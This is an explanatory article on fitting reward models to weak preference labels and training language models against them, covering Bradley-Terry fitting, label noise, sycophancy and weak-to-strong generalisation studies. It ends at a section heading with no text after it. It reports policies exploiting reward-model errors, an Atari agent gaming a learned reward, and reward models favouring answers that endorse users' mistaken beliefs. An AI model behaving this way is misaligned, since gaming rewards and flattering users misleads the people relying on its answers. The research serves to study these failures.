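# Fitting a reward model to weak preference labels and training a language model on it

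## What are the two stages, and what makes preference labels weak?

A language model first learns to predict text by training on a very large collection of it. This pretraining gives the model knowledge and skills but does not make it follow instructions or tell the truth, so developers train it further. One widely used method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people pick the best of several responses to the same prompt. In the first stage, developers use these choices to fit a reward model, a second model that can score any response. It learns to give the responses people picked higher scores than the ones they passed over. In the second stage, developers train the original language model, now called the *policy*, to produce responses with high scores.

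The reward model and the language model trained on it both depend on these choices, many of which are wrong. A hurried person may pick the answer that sounds confident, and a small model acting as judge may miss an arithmetic error. Labels are weak when the person, model or rule that produces them often errs on the task, and that source is called a weak labeller. The true reward of a response measures what developers actually want from it, and a reward model fitted to weak labels is a stand-in for that measure. Training on weak labels can still produce a model that is better than the labels, but it can also produce one that exploits their faults.

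### Fitting scores to pairs

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. Researchers collect comparisons and not marks out of ten for a practical reason: Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, found it much easier for people to be consistent when comparing than when giving absolute scores. Turning picks into scores then takes an assumption about how the two relate. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

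$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $r$ is the score, and the sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning the comparison. A response that leads by 1 point has a 73% chance, and one that leads by 2 points has an 88% chance. Christiano and colleagues point out that Elo ratings in chess work in much the same way, since the gap between two players' ratings gives the estimated chance that one beats the other.

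To fit the reward model, developers adjust it until the labels in the data are as probable as possible under this formula. That amounts to minimising the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

Suppose the reward model scores one response 2 points higher than another. The pair adds 0.13 to the loss if the label agrees with that ranking and 2.13 if it disagrees. The largest corrections therefore come from pairs where the scores strongly contradict the label, whether or not the label is correct.

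Only differences between scores matter, so the zero point is arbitrary. The reward model is usually a language model itself. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, took a model already trained to write summaries and added an output layer that returns a single number. A reward model built this way starts with whatever it learned in pretraining, which matters a good deal when the labels are poor.

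### Using the scores to train the policy

In reinforcement learning, the policy generates a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm (most often proximal policy optimisation, PPO) makes high-scoring responses more likely. If the score is all that counts, "the policy may exploit reward-model errors", as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts it. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty:

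$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The policy is $\pi$, and the reference model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, is a copy of the policy from before this stage. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that movement is penalized. For a single response, the penalty is $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. If the policy is ten times as likely as the reference model to produce a response, the penalty is $2.3\beta$, or 0.23 points of reward when $\beta$ is 0.1. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It stops the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer, and it keeps responses close to the kind the reward model was trained on, where its scores are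 meaningful.

The other use of a reward model involves no reinforcement learning. Developers sample $n$ responses to each prompt, keep the one with the highest score (best-of-n selection), and train the policy on the responses they kept, which is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Kim, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback*, used one reward model both ways. They built about 20,000 conversations by sampling four responses at a time and keeping the highest-scoring one, and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on them. They then trained that model further against the same reward model, using PPO with a KL penalty.

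*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on the preference pairs without a separate reward model, using a loss much like the one above. The quantity $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ replaces the score, so a labelling error affects the policy directly.

### Where weak labels come from

People often disagree about which output is better, even when a team collects its labels carefully. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes OpenAI's InstructGPT models, reports that its screened contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Researchers in the summarisation project of Stiennon and colleagues agreed with each other at the same rate. These rates don't measure accuracy, because two people can make the same mistake and some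 disagreement is only a matter of taste.

Labels become less reliable when labellers have less time or expertise. In the 2017 experiments of Christiano and colleagues, contractors read a task description of a sentence or two and then spent three to five seconds on each comparison. The researchers designed their reward model to assume that 10% of answers were random. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues asked hired labellers to pick the best of four summaries. The labellers agreed with the researchers 46% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing and about 60% agreement among the researchers themselves. Some labellers seem to have checked for copied sentences as a quick test of accuracy. The models trained on their choices mostly copied whole sentences from the source, though this may be partly because the instructions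 penalised inaccuracy but not copying.

A systematic error follows a pattern that a model can learn, while random label noise is unrelated to the content of the responses. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) argue in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* that the errors of small models and hurried people on complex text tasks tend to be systematic, because they come from failures of reasoning or from social biases.

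User behaviour is a cheaper source of preference labels. Search engines learned from clicks how to rank results before anyone used reward models to train chatbots, and Stiennon and colleagues trace their method back to that work. But a click or a thumbs-up shows what appealed to a user, who may have been unable to tell whether the answer was right.

In AI feedback, a language model compares responses using a rubric that people wrote. UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, contains GPT-4's ratings of four responses to each of 64,000 prompts. Whether such labels are weak depends on whether the judging model can do the task.

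The crudest labellers are rules of thumb. Kim and colleagues generated responses with models of several sizes and assumed that the larger model's answer was better, and likewise the answer from a model with more or better examples in its prompt. They write that these assumptions "are often wrong", and they filtered the pairs before fitting a model to the 13,000 that remained. In *Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models*, Hauptvogel, Ostendorff and colleagues (2024) checked even simpler rules against human choices in a dataset from the AI company Anthropic. "Prefer the longer response" was right 52% of the time. "Prefer the response with fewer offensive words" was right 60% of the time, but it applied to barely one pair in a hundred. The length rule was right close to 70% of the time on another dataset, labelled mostly by graduate students, so how weak a labeller is depends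 on the task.

### Making labels weak on purpose

Researchers studying weak labels need to know which ones are wrong, but nobody knows this for tasks beyond the labeller's ability. Researchers therefore start with data that has trusted labels and create weak labels for it. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) established this approach in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They trained a small model on the correct labels for half the data and had it label the other half. Then they trained a much larger model on the small model's labels. They also trained a large model on correct labels as a ceiling for comparison.

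*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) follows the same recipe for reward models, with models of 1 to 2 billion parameters labelling for models of 8 billion. The small model gives a soft label, the probability $q$ that the first response is better. The large reward model gives its own probability $p$ and is trained to minimise $-q\log p - (1-q)\log(1-p)$. An uncertain label therefore separates the two responses' scores less than a confident one does.

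Both substitutes for a struggling human have problems. Burns and colleagues concede that small models may not make the mistakes people would make when judging work too hard for them. They add that future models may imitate human errors more easily than today's large models imitate those of small ones, which would make their results too optimistic. Ye and colleagues also hired people and gave them 30 to 60 seconds per comparison. Training on those choices gave similar results to training on reliable simulated comparisons, so haste alone may not make labels very weak on everyday instructions.

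The usual yardstick for such experiments is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\mathrm{PGR} = \frac{\text{strong model on weak labels} - \text{weak labeller}}{\text{strong model on correct labels} - \text{weak labeller}}$$

A PGR of 0 means no gain over the labeller, and 1 means that training on the weak labels worked as well as training on correct ones. In an image experiment by Burns and colleagues, AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, labelled photographs correctly 56.6% of the time. A classifier built on a much stronger vision model reached 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% when trained on correct labels. The PGR is (64.2 − 56.6) / (74.9 − 56.6) = 7.6 / 18.3 ≈ 0.415.

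PGR needs careful interpretation. In the same experiment, a different strong model had a higher PGR, 57.8%, but an accuracy of only 60.7%; its ceiling was lower, so there was less to recover. The ratio also becomes meaningless when the ceiling is very close to the weak labeller's performance, and Le and colleagues report one PGR of 1,537.5%.

### Why use such labels at all

One reason to use weak labels is that human labels are expensive. InstructGPT needed a team of about 40 contractors, who ranked four to nine responses per prompt, and its reward-model data included some 33,000 prompts. A small model or a rule can label any number of pairs.

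Preference labels are also weak when people lack the competence to judge the output. Burns and colleagues imagine a model that writes a million lines of complicated code. No person could reliably judge whether the code does what the user intended or is safe to run. Spending more on labelling would not change that, so weak labels are the only ones available for this kind of work.

They are optimistic because the model may not have to learn any new ability from the labels. A model that can write complicated code, for example, should, they argue, already represent in some form whether the code follows the user's instructions. The labels then only have to indicate which of the model's representations is wanted. Their tests give this some support. With the largest models, a prompt containing five worked examples did about as well as fine-tuning on many language tasks, so much of the ability was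 there beforehand. But many of those tasks had probably appeared in the pretraining text in some form, and an ability that no human text shows could be harder to bring out.

Burns and colleagues themselves raise a simpler objection, that training on weak labels rewards the model for reproducing them, including their mistakes. With unlimited data and a perfect fit, the strong model would copy the labeller, and the PGR would be zero.

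### From Atari to weak-to-strong generalisation

Before the method was used on language models, Akrour and colleagues learned a reward from human comparisons and then optimised it on small control problems in 2012. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues scaled the method up to deep neural networks, with Atari games and simulated robots. People compared video clips one or two seconds long, and 700 comparisons were enough for the robots to come close to what reinforcement learning achieved with the real reward. But people had to keep making comparisons during training. When the researchers gathered them all at the start, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to endless rallies.

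Ziegler and colleagues applied the two stages to language models in 2019, using a version of GPT-2 and a KL penalty borrowed from earlier work on dialogue. A year later, Stiennon and colleagues trained a summarising model whose output people preferred to human-written summaries 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a model ten times its size that had only learned to imitate such summaries. InstructGPT extended the method to instructions in general in 2022. These projects treated poor labels as a problem to fix during labelling. Stiennon and colleagues, for example, trained their labellers, answered their questions in a chat room and monitored their agreement with the researchers throughout.

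In 2023, Burns and colleagues asked how much a strong model could learn from bad labels. They tested this on, among other data, the comparisons OpenAI had used to fit ChatGPT's reward models. The large models beat their weak labellers there, but usually recovered only about a tenth of the gap between those labellers and a large model trained on ground-truth labels. The study measured only how often the reward model picked the right response in a pair. It left out the reinforcement learning step, and listed as future work whether a reward model fitted to weak labels could withstand a policy optimised against it.

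High accuracy on test pairs does not show that a reward model will work well for training a policy. The pairs contain existing responses, whereas a policy in training produces new ones and learns to favour those that score highest, including any that score higher than they should. We therefore need to know which errors in the weak labels carry over to the reward model and, if the reward model is better than its labels, how much of that advantage remains after a policy is optimised against it.

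## Which labelling errors does a reward model average out, and which does it learn?

### Random flips

Suppose that a careful labeller would prefer the first of two responses with probability $p$. Now let something unrelated to the responses, such as a slip of the mouse, reverse the label with probability $e$. The first response can win in two ways: the careful judgement favours it and the label stands, or the careful judgement goes against it and the label flips. The share of labels in its favour is therefore

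$$p' = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = e + (1-2e)\,p$$

If the better response wins a comparison with probability $p$ and each label is flipped with probability $e$, it wins in the observed labels with probability $p' = (1-e)p + e(1-p)$. With $p = 0.70$ and $e = 0.20$, $p'$ is 0.62. Rearranging gives $p' - \tfrac12 = (1-2e)(p - \tfrac12)$, so the better response still wins most of its comparisons as long as $e$ is below one half. When $e$ is exactly one half, both responses are equally likely to win, and above that the labels favour the worse one. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove the same relation for DPO in *ROPO*, where flips move the trained model's preference probability by $2e\,|p - \tfrac12|$.

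Flips still shrink the score gaps between responses, and more data does not correct this. If 20% of labels are flipped, a preference rate of 0.70 falls to 0.62, and under the Bradley-Terry formula the gap falls from ln(0.70/0.30) = 0.85 to 0.49. Strong preferences shrink more. A pair on which the careful labeller is 99% sure should have a gap of 4.60, but the flips cut it to 1.35, and no pair can have a gap above ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.39. The shrunken gaps also no longer add up across three or more responses, so no single set of scores fits all the pairs exactly. If labellers compare every pair equally often, the fitted order is still correct.

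Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a reward model only needs to put responses in the right order, because it is used to identify the good response among several. This is true for best-of-n selection, but in reinforcement learning the size of the gaps between scores also matters, because training balances the score against a KL penalty. Halving every gap has the same effect as doubling the penalty's coefficient, $\beta$.

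Flips also increase the number of labels needed. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) gives an error bound for a version of DPO that corrects for flips. The bound grows by a factor of $1/(1-2e)$, where $e$ is the flip rate, and shrinks with the square root of the number of labels. At a flip rate of 20%, the factor is 1.67, so it takes about 2.8 times as many labels to get the same bound as with no flips. At 40%, it takes 25 times as many.

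### Errors with a direction

The Bradley-Terry formula allows for one kind of labelling error. In the derivation by Sun and colleagues, each response has a fixed quality $r$, and each labeller adds a personal bias to it and picks the response with the higher total. If the difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution centred on zero, the share of labellers who pick the first response is exactly $\sigma(r_1 - r_2)$.

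Now suppose the biases centre on some other value $m$ that depends on the response, say half a point for anything that sounds confident. The same reasoning gives

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\big((r_1 + m_1) - (r_2 + m_2)\big)$$

and the best-fitting score is $r + m$. Nothing in the labels separates the two terms. A thousand times as many labels would only measure their sum more precisely.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, apply this distinction to labellers' state while they work. If stress pushes judgements in either direction equally often, it adds noise that averages out as labels accumulate. But if stress persistently pushes judgements in the same direction, the resulting bias remains after aggregation, and hiring many independent labellers doesn't remove it if they all share it. They propose this as a hypothesis and ran no experiment,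 so whether working conditions shift preferences in one direction is still open.

### A worked example

Take one prompt with three possible answers. A is right, B is wrong but plausible, and C is plainly wrong. The weak labeller prefers A to C 90% of the time, but prefers A to B only 40% of the time. The odds are then 9 to 1 for A over C and 1.5 to 1 for B over A. Taking logarithms and setting C's score to zero gives the fitted scores:

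| Answer | Quality | Share of the reference model's output | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | 40% | 2.20 |
| B | wrong but plausible | 10% | 2.60 |
| C | plainly wrong | 50% | 0 |

The scores also imply that B beats C 93% of the time, whether or not the labeller ever compared the two.

Random flips at any ordinary rate could not have produced this ranking. If a careful labeller preferred A to B 70% of the time, the flip rate on that pair would have to be 75% to bring the figure down to 40%. With random flips at 20%, A's chance of winning a majority of the labels rises from 68% with ten labels to 99% with a hundred. With the weak labeller in the example, it falls from 17% to under 2%.

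If we draw pairs of answers from the reference model and keep those that contain the right answer (A) and a wrong one (B or C), A is paired with C five times as often as with B, so the labeller is right on 82% of these pairs. The fitted reward model gives its highest score to B, a wrong answer, but it always ranks A above C. It is therefore right on 83% of the pairs, which makes it slightly more accurate than its labels.

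Real datasets rarely contain repeated labels for one pair. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling with a public leaderboard on which people had compared 130 chatbots 1.7 million times, so each chatbot appeared in over 26,000 comparisons on average. In reward-model data, a response typically appears in only one comparison. The reward model therefore averages labels across similar pairs, and the 40% in the example describes the labeller's record over many prompts that pair a plausible wrong answer with a right one.

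### Agreement with the user

Labellers' preference for answers that agree with the user is a well-documented systematic error. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse what a reward model with unlimited data and capacity learns from it. For prompts in which the user holds a false belief, they pair responses that endorse the belief with responses that correct it, and average the log-odds that labellers prefer the endorsing response. If the Bradley-Terry formula can represent the labellers' preferences, the fitted reward is higher on average for agreement exactly when this average is positive. If the formula fits imperfectly, the same conclusion holds when the labellers' bias is large enough relative to the fitting error.

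The side that wins fewer comparisons can still get the higher fitted reward. Suppose agreement wins 60% of the time on nine-tenths of the pairs, and only 1% of the time on the rest, where the correction is unusually good. The average log-odds for agreement are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, so the fitted reward leans slightly towards correction. A few comparisons on which labellers are nearly unanimous can outweigh many on which they lean mildly the wrong way. The average can still mislead, because only the unusually good corrections in this example score above the agreeing answers.

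Shapira and colleagues tested existing reward models for such a tilt by adding a user's mistaken suggestion to factual questions. For each question, they generated 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with public reward models. The endorsing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Shapira and colleagues did not trace the tilt to particular labels, but they point to earlier work by Sharma and colleagues, who found that people were more likely to prefer responses matching the user's beliefs even after allowing for truthfulness.

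They also conjecture, but did not test, that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt labels the responses, since someone with a misconception will tend to favour the answer that shares it. If so, having someone else label the responses would remove part of the error at little cost.

### What happens when researchers flip labels

According to the derivation, random flips should barely affect how often a reward model ranks pairs correctly, but should lower its confidence. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) found that pattern in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*. They fitted reward models to four public preference datasets, starting from four language models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters, and flipped a growing share of the training labels at random. Accuracy changed little until they had flipped 30–40% of the labels. At 30%, the reward models kept 79–95% of their best accuracy,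 depending on the dataset and the starting model.

Those percentages make the result look somewhat better than it is, because guessing already gets half the pairs right. If a reward model's best accuracy is 70%, a model that keeps 79% of that is right on 55% of pairs. The lowest figure came from a 7-billion-parameter model on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of conversations labelled for helpfulness and harmlessness. On UltraFeedback, the dataset with GPT-4's ratings, every model kept at least 93%.

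With more flips, the probabilities that the reward models gave to the better response clustered around 0.5, as the formula predicts. Because the models had been overconfident, this made them better calibrated. On UltraFeedback, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.183 without added flips to 0.086 with 30%. Shen and colleagues conclude that flipping labels makes predictions less certain and seldom reverses them.

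A standard accuracy test detects little of the effect of swapped labels, as Wu (2026) shows in *Aligning to Illusions*. Wu trained two reward models, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters, on the 160,800 training pairs of HH-RLHF with between 0% and 50% of the labels swapped. Swapping 10% lowered accuracy by 0.9 percentage points. The average score gap between the preferred and the rejected response shrank much faster, halving at 16% swaps for the smaller model and at 33% for the larger one. At 50%, the models made almost no confident correct predictions, but confident wrong predictions had not become more common.

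Wu also found that the scores depended more on response length as the labels got noisier, an effect the derivation leaves out. The correlation between score and length rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% swapped. With 50% swapped, the labels carry no information, yet the rank correlation between score and length was still 0.39. When noise weakens what the reward model learns from the labels, any biases it has from pretraining make up a larger part of the score, so random label noise can leave it with a systematic error.

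In another part of the experiment, Wu chose which 30% of the labels to swap. Swapping the labels on the pairs with the largest score gaps preserved most of the signal, while swapping those on the closest pairs nearly destroyed it. Neither treatment is random noise, because each reverses every label in the chosen group. People are also most likely to mislabel close pairs, so a 30% error rate could do more harm in practice than random flipping suggests.

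Finer labels seem to survive moderate noise as well. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, used a dataset in which people rate a comparison on seven levels, from "significantly worse" to "significantly better". They replaced a share of these ratings with random ones and fitted an 8-billion-parameter reward model designed for graded labels. They tested it on RewardBench and RM-Bench, two collections of pairs in which the better response is known:

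| Ratings replaced at random | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.843 | 0.654 |
| 25% | 0.804 | 0.655 |
| 50% | 0.757 | 0.629 |
| 75% | 0.722 | 0.597 |
| 100% | 0.532 | 0.452 |

These percentages count replaced ratings, not reversed ones. A random draw from seven levels puts a clear preference on the wrong side only three times in seven, so replacing 25% of the ratings reverses about 11% of them. For that rate of reversal, a loss of four points on RewardBench is not especially small. The score on reasoning questions fell most, from 0.804 to 0.722.

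In a second test, Afsharrad and colleagues moved ratings by one level, up or down with equal probability. Even when they moved every rating, the RewardBench score was 0.846. They report this as evidence of robustness to systematic bias, but the shifts had no consistent direction, and moving a rating by one level can turn a slight preference into a tie but never into the opposite preference. The test shows that a reward model can learn from inexact ratings. It does not cover a labeller like the one in the worked example, who gets one kind of comparison wrong more often than right.

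### How many labels in public datasets are wrong?

Liang and colleagues cite studies that estimate the noise in preference data at 20–40%. These estimates depend heavily on the method, since nobody has the correct labels to check against.

One way to estimate the rate of labelling errors is from how often labellers agree. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) notes that Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowd workers about 63% of the time. If two people err independently and equally often, 63% agreement means that each is wrong on about 25% of pairs. The 73% agreement among InstructGPT's labellers would mean an error rate of about 16%. This calculation counts differences of taste as errors and misses shared mistakes.

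Another method uses trained models to find suspicious labels. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used Cleanlab, a tool that flags labels that contradict a model's predictions, on five public datasets. It flagged 1.4% of the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% in HelpSteer, 6.1% in UltraFeedback, 39% in HH-RLHF and 48% in SHP, which is based on Reddit responses.

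The two high figures probably overstate the share of wrong comparisons. Pan and colleagues treat each response as a separate example with its own score, and their 321,600 examples from HH-RLHF are exactly twice the number of pairs. But a preferred response may only be less bad than the alternative, so a model that scores it alone may classify its label as wrong even when the comparison was correct. The low figures can miss errors that follow a simple rule, because a model that has learned the rule won't detect them.

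Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, each seeing the data in a different order. For every pair, they averaged the models' score gaps, meaning the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's. The average was negative on about 25% of the training pairs, so the models tended to rank the rejected response higher even though they had trained on the opposite label. The researchers then compared human labels with GPT-4's judgements on a separate set of pairs. GPT-4 agreed with the human label on 96% of the 500 pairs with the highest gaps, 54% of those with gaps near zero, and 16% of the 500 with the lowest. Many of the labels that the reward models contradicted therefore seem to have been wrong, which is direct evidence that reward models can average out errors in human data.

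Wang and colleagues also trained new reward models on separate slices of the data. Models trained on the 20% of pairs with the smallest gaps did worse than guessing, and models trained on the next 20% did about as well as guessing. This is hard to reconcile with Wu's result, and the two experiments don't resolve the disagreement. If a reward model learns so little from close pairs, reversing them should do little harm, but it did the most harm.

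A vote among reward models can only reveal errors that the models did not learn. In the worked example, every reward model fitted to the labels would score B above A, so the vote would count the 60% of labels that prefer B as correct and flag the 40% that rightly prefer A. Switching the flagged labels to B would remove the only evidence in A's favour. Ten models trained on the same labels also share the errors those labels have in common, so the 25% figure is a poor measure of systematic error in HH-RLHF.

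### Which errors a student can inherit

Whether a reward model learns a labelling error or averages it out depends on whether the error forms a pattern in the labels and whether the model can represent that pattern. Recent theory describes this in terms of a student, the model fitted to the weak labels, and its supervisor.

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, study a student that learns by minimising squared error and whose predictions are a linear function of the labels. In the main case, it keeps the part of the labels it can represent and discards the rest. The supervisor's error splits in the same way, into a part $\delta_{\text{in}}$ that the student can represent and a part $\delta_{\text{out}}$ that it cannot:

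$$\text{supervisor's error} = \|\delta_{\text{in}}\|^2 + \|\delta_{\text{out}}\|^2, \qquad \text{student's error} = A + \|\delta_{\text{in}}\|^2$$

Here $A$ is the error the student would make even with correct labels, because it cannot represent the truth perfectly. The student reproduces all of the first part of the supervisor's error and none of the second, so it has a lower error than its supervisor exactly when the second part is larger than $A$.

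Two equally accurate supervisors can therefore differ greatly in usefulness. Li and Cai construct two cases in which the supervisors' average squared error is 5, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other, depending on whether the largest component of the supervisors' error falls outside what the student can represent. A developer who chose the most accurate labeller, or weighted several labellers by accuracy, could easily end up with a worse student.

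In the worked example, a reward model that could not tell plausible wrong answers from right ones would have to give A and B the same score. It would not learn the labeller's error, but it could not rank the two answers correctly either. A large language model can tell them apart, at least by their style. It can also represent length, confidence and flattery, so by this account it filters out very little of a labeller's preference for them. This is also the basis of Burns and colleagues' concern that strong models may imitate their supervisors' mistakes. However, the theory does not apply exactly, because fine-tuning a whole language model is not linear and the usual loss for preference pairs is not squared error.

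Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study reward learning specifically and replace the linear student with a two-layer neural network. In their model, the true reward is a sum of components, one for each task, and each component depends on a single direction in input space. Pretraining gives the student a small subspace for each task that contains the right direction, but not the direction itself. The weak model is specialised in one task and closely approximates that task's direction. The student then trains on the weak model's scores, using inputs that come almost entirely from that task's subspace.

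The student provably finds the direction, and the number of training steps it needs grows roughly as $s^{3/2}$, where $s$ is the size of the subspace, and does not depend on the size $d$ of the whole input space. If $d$ is 10,000 and $s$ is 100, the student needs on the order of 1,000 steps, whereas a learner without the subspace would need at least on the order of 10,000 examples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. This result partly makes precise the idea that weak labels need only point to something the strong model already represents.

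According to Awano and Suzuki, however, the student's error in direction cannot fall below the largest of three quantities: the error in the weak model's scores, the error in the weak model's own direction, and the share of training inputs that belong to other tasks. Pretraining reduces the number of examples the student needs, but the student still learns the weak model's error. The proof requires all three quantities to be at most about $1/\sqrt{s}$, which is 0.1 when $s$ is 100, so it covers a weak labeller who is roughly right everywhere but not one who prefers B to A. It also assumes idealised random inputs and uses numerical scores, whereas reward modelling normally uses preference pairs. The supporting experiments use synthetic data.

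Li and Cai prove that unlabelled data cannot, in general, be used to predict which errors a student will inherit. They describe two situations with the same inputs, supervisor outputs and trained students, which differ only in the true values. Training on one supervisor's labels lowers the squared error by 3 in the first situation and raises it by 1 in the second, and no amount of unlabelled data would distinguish the two.

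Correct labels can reveal labelling errors that unlabelled answers cannot, and in this theory the number needed to choose among supervisors does not grow with the size of the student's representation. With $m$ supervisors, there are at most $m-1$ unknown quantities to estimate. In the worked example, a small number of trusted comparisons between A and B answers would reveal that the labeller has the two the wrong way round.

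## How far can a reward model surpass the labels it was fitted to?

### ChatGPT's preference data

In 2023, Burns and colleagues tested this on OpenAI's ChatGPT comparisons. A small reward model gave soft labels to half of the data, and a larger one trained on those labels for a single pass. In one pairing, the small model was about as capable as GPT-2 and the larger one about as capable as GPT-3.5.

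The students usually recovered about 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20%, even when the two models were fairly close in size. On 22 standard language benchmarks, the largest students often recovered more than half. Burns and colleagues did not explain the difference.

Averaging alone could account for a PGR of 10%. In the worked example, the labeller is right on 81.7% of the pairs, the reward model is right on 83.3%, and a model fitted to correct labels is right on all of them. The PGR is therefore 9%, even though the reward model ranks B above A.

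Part of the shortfall on the ChatGPT data came from training too long. When the labeller and student were close in size, the student's accuracy on the human labels typically rose throughout training, but when the gap was large, it often began to fall well before the end of the single pass. The students never saw an example twice, so they were overfitting to the labeller's pattern of errors rather than memorising particular examples.

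Students agreed with their labellers more often than the labellers were right, so they must have copied some mistakes. If a labeller is right on 70% of pairs and the student agrees with it on 80%, they must make the same mistake on at least 10%. Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, despite having more capacity to copy them. Burns and colleagues suggest that another model's errors may be hard for a pretrained model to fit when data is limited.

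They built an artificial case from science questions to see what happens when the labeller's errors are easy to fit. The student was a linear classifier that received every feature the labeller used, so it could reproduce the labeller's labels exactly. It barely improved on the labeller, much as Li and Cai's theory would suggest.

Burns and colleagues also tried closing the gap in stages, with the small model labelling data for a somewhat larger one, which then labelled data for a larger one still. On chess puzzles, students recovered a smaller share of the gap as it widened, so using intermediate models worked better than training the largest model directly on the small model's labels. On the preference data, the share recovered did not fall as the gap widened, and intermediate models brought no improvement in preliminary experiments.

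### Training on the responses before the labels

The method that worked best on the preference data adds a training step that uses no labels. Before fitting the large reward model to the weak labels, Burns and colleagues trained it to predict the text of every conversation and response in the comparison data, regardless of which responses people had preferred. This step, which they call generative fine-tuning, is meant to make features that matter for judging responses more prominent inside the model, so that it has less to learn from the weak labels.

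Generative fine-tuning raised PGR by about 10 to 20 percentage points, even though the ceiling model received the same extra training. However, some of the responses came from people or stronger models, so the text may have carried information that would be missing if every response came from a weaker model.

When they combined this step with early stopping, PGR reached 30–40%, close to the results on benchmarks and chess. But they stopped training when accuracy on the true labels peaked, and a developer who has only weak labels cannot identify that point. Stopping according to the weak labels is possible but works less well. On the language benchmarks, it gained about 5 points of PGR over training to the end, while stopping according to the true labels gained 15. The 30–40% figure is therefore what a developer could expect if someone found an equally good stopping rule that didn't need true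 labels.

Correct labels can also be useful after training on weak ones. On a set of language benchmarks, Burns and colleagues used correct labels to train a linear classifier on the internal activations of a frozen large model, and it averaged 72% accuracy. When they first fine-tuned the model on weak labels, the same kind of classifier reached 78%. Fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels gave 82%. Training on weak labels had made the right distinction easier to read from the activations, even though the model's own answers still reproduced some of the labeller's mistakes. A developer with few trusted labels might do well to use them last, though this experiment did not include preference data.

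### Letting the student disagree

The auxiliary confidence loss changes what the student is trained to predict. Let $q$ again be the labeller's probability that the first response is better, and $\hat p$ the student's own probability rounded to 0 or 1. The training target becomes

$$(1-\alpha)\,q + \alpha\,\hat p$$

so $\alpha$ sets how far the student may trust itself. Burns and colleagues raised it from zero over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. They chose the rounding threshold so that half of each batch rounded up, which assumes that the two labels are equally common.

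For a pair in the worked example, the labeller might give the right answer, A, a 40% chance of being better than B. If the student gives A a 70% chance, that probability rounds to 1, and with $\alpha$ at 0.5 the target is 0.70, which favours A even though the label favours B. If the student had started at 45%, its probability would have rounded to 0 and the target would have been 0.20, further from the truth than the label. The method strengthens whichever answer the student already favours, so it helps only if pretraining has led the student to favour the right answer on most of the pairs the labeller gets wrong.

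On the language benchmarks, with the smallest labeller and the largest student, the method raised the median performance gap recovered (PGR) from about 25% to nearly 80%, and students copied fewer of the labeller's errors. With smaller students, it did slightly worse than plain training.

The benefit does not seem to carry over to preference data. Le and colleagues tested the confidence loss on reward models from two model families, using six preference datasets. It beat plain training on the dataset the labels came from in only six of the twelve cases, and on average the student ended up slightly further from the ceiling.

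Discarding doubtful labels is a simpler way to limit the damage. Burns and colleagues tested this on benchmarks and chess, keeping only the 5–20% of labels that the labeller was most confident about. It helped when the labels were about 60% accurate, but not when they were 70–80% accurate.

### A search by AI agents

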